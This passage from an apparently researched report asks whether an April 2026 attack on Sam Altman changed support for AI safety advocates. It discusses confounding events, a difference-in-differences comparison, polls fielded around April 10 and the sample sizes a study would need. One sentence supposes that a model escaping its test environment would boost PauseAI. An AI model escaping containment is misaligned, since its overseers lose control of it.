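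Other influences on public concern about AI were changing at the same time. Engagious (2026) tested political messages, and in the first round supported a warning about catastrophic risk with quotations from Altman, Elon Musk and Anthropic's Dario Amodei. This was fairly convincing to liberals but not to conservatives. Before the second round, details emerged of an incident at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and the researchers replaced the quotations with the incident. The new message was much more persuasive. A poll taken after the incident would tend to show more concern about AI than one taken in March, even if the April attack had reduced concern.

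The end of the "before" period is also hard to date. OpenAI locked down its offices in November 2025 over an alleged threat from a founder of Stop AI, and someone shot at an Indianapolis councilman's home a few days before the attack on Altman. Navigator Research took its baseline in December 2025, after the press had linked safety activists to a threat of violence.

### Comparing safety advocates with other critics

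A better method compares the change in support for safety groups with the change for critics whom nobody has linked to the attack, such as unions or religious leaders. Economists call this a difference-in-differences comparison:

- **Estimated effect** = (safety groups after − safety groups before) − (other critics after − other critics before)

Suppose people rate safety groups and union critics of AI on a scale from 0 to 100. After the attack, the safety groups' rating falls from 50 to 47, while the union critics' rises from 55 to 57. Comparing before and after gives a loss of 3 points for safety groups. But if general anger about AI was raising all critics' ratings by the same 2 points, safety groups would have reached 52 without the attack, so the attack lowered their rating by 5 points.

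That conclusion assumes that support for both would have changed by the same amount without the attack, even if it started at different levels. Researchers can partly check this by seeing whether the two moved together in the months before April, but they can never observe what would have happened afterwards without the attack.

The assumption may not hold over a long period. The Centre for Future Generations tested messages on 1,063 people and found that those about risks to jobs and children had the most potential to mobilise them, and those about extinction the least. People who care mainly about jobs may respond to different news than people who care mainly about extinction. Layoffs at a large company would help union critics more, while a model that escapes its test environment would help PauseAI more. The pope's encyclical on AI in May 2026 could have raised support only for religious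 critics. A comparison that covers only a few weeks around April 10 would avoid most of these events.

The attack might also have reduced support for unions, the comparison group, if some people blamed all critics of AI for it. The method would then underestimate the harm to safety groups.

The method can mislead badly with the wrong comparison, as Annenberg's figures show. Between its two surveys, opposition to local data centers rose by 11.8 points, while the share of people who thought the government had done too little about AI rose by 2.5. Subtracting one from the other suggests that the attack lowered support for the safety strand by 9.3 points, which is probably too much to be chance. But opinion had already begun to turn against data centers in February and March, according to three trackers that Lichtenberg cites, so the two trends weren't parallel. The Indianapolis shooting also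 linked opponents of data centers to violence. People in every strand may want more regulation, so the 2.5 points don't measure support for safety advocates in particular.

### Surveys in the field on April 10

When an unexpected event happens during a survey, it creates a natural experiment. Researchers can compare people who answered just before the news with people who answered just after it, because almost nothing else changes in such a short time.

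| Poll | When | Questions on AI | Use for measuring the effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change Research, described by Swartz | April 3–7 | Yes | Before the attack only |
| The Economist/YouGov | April 10–13 | None among the first 52 | None |
| Verasight | Published April 20 | Yes | Possible, if interviews began before April 10 |
| Fox News | Published April 23 | Yes | Probably after the attack only |

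The Economist/YouGov (2026) interviewed 1,748 adults starting on Friday, April 10, and The Philadelphia Inquirer reports that news of the attack first broke late that day. People who answered earlier on Friday could have been compared with those who answered after the news, but the poll asked about Iran, Donald Trump and the economy, and none of its first 52 questions was about AI. The same series did ask about AI seven weeks later, according to Weimer (2026), in *Americans See AI’s Promise. They Just Don’t Trust It*, but that was too late for this comparison.

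Verasight's *What Do American Voters Think About AI Regulation?* (2026) surveyed 2,840 voters, 57% of whom wanted significant regulation of AI. The report doesn't give interview dates. If some interviews came before the attack and some after, Verasight could compare the two groups by splitting its data by day. The comparison would still measure support for regulation, not for safety groups, and people who answer a survey right away may differ from those who take several days.

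The Fox News poll found that 63% of voters thought AI hurt privacy and 56% thought it hurt job creation (Balara, 2026, *Voters see AI as a risk to privacy and paychecks*). Its questions differ too much from Change Research's for a meaningful comparison.

### How many people a study would need

The best-known experiments on radicals found that they raised support for moderates by about 0.14 standard deviations. A study of the April attack should be able to detect an effect at least that small, in either direction. Researchers usually accept a 5% risk of a false alarm and want an 80% chance of detecting a real effect, known as 80% power. These choices correspond to the values 1.96 and 0.84 in the standard formula for comparing two equal groups:

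- People per group = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / 0.14² = 2 × 7.84 / 0.0196 = 800

The study needs 800 people before the attack and 800 after it. If the effect were half as large (0.07), it would need 3,200 in each group.

Comparing safety groups with union critics takes more people because chance affects four averages instead of two. If different people rate each group at each time, the study needs 1,600 people for each average, or 6,400 in all. It needs fewer people if everyone rates both groups. If a person's two ratings have a correlation of 0.5, 800 people before and 800 after are again enough.

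Weighting respondents to match the population also makes polls less precise. Annenberg Public Policy Center's second survey had 1,320 respondents, but after weighting they were only as informative as about 790 people chosen at random, which is almost exactly the required number. On a question to which about 65% say yes, an effect of 0.14 standard deviations equals 6.7 percentage points. Annenberg's surveys therefore had roughly an 80% chance of detecting a net change of that size in support for regulation, and their results are hard to reconcile with a fall that large.

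The Economist/YouGov poll would not have been quite sensitive enough even with the right questions. If a quarter of its respondents had answered before the news broke, it could have reliably detected only effects of about 0.15 or more, and weighting would have reduced its sensitivity further.

### What the indirect evidence supports

No published study appears to have measured how the attack affected support for safety advocates or their influence on policy.

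Public demand for AI regulation very likely didn't collapse after the attack, since several polls with different methods agree on this. The response to Coxon and the attention from senators, unions and the Vatican also make it fairly certain that the attack didn't exclude safety advocates from politics. But later events could have repaired any damage done in April, and polls taken months apart wouldn't show a loss of support that lasted a few weeks.

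There is very little evidence that violence produced the gains of autumn 2026. Most of the rise in AI's political importance came too late to be attributed to the attack, and stronger models, resignations and the election explain it better. The attack may still have made a small difference in either direction. None of the polls described here could have detected a change of two or three points in support for safety groups, even if pollsters had asked about those groups.

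The effect may also have varied between groups. PauseAI had a slight but direct connection to the suspect, so it could have lost volunteers while the Future of Life Institute gained invitations. PauseAI could help test this by publishing how many new volunteers it has gained each week since January 2026. A drop in the week of April 10 that other campaign groups didn't share would be better evidence of harm than any national poll taken so far.
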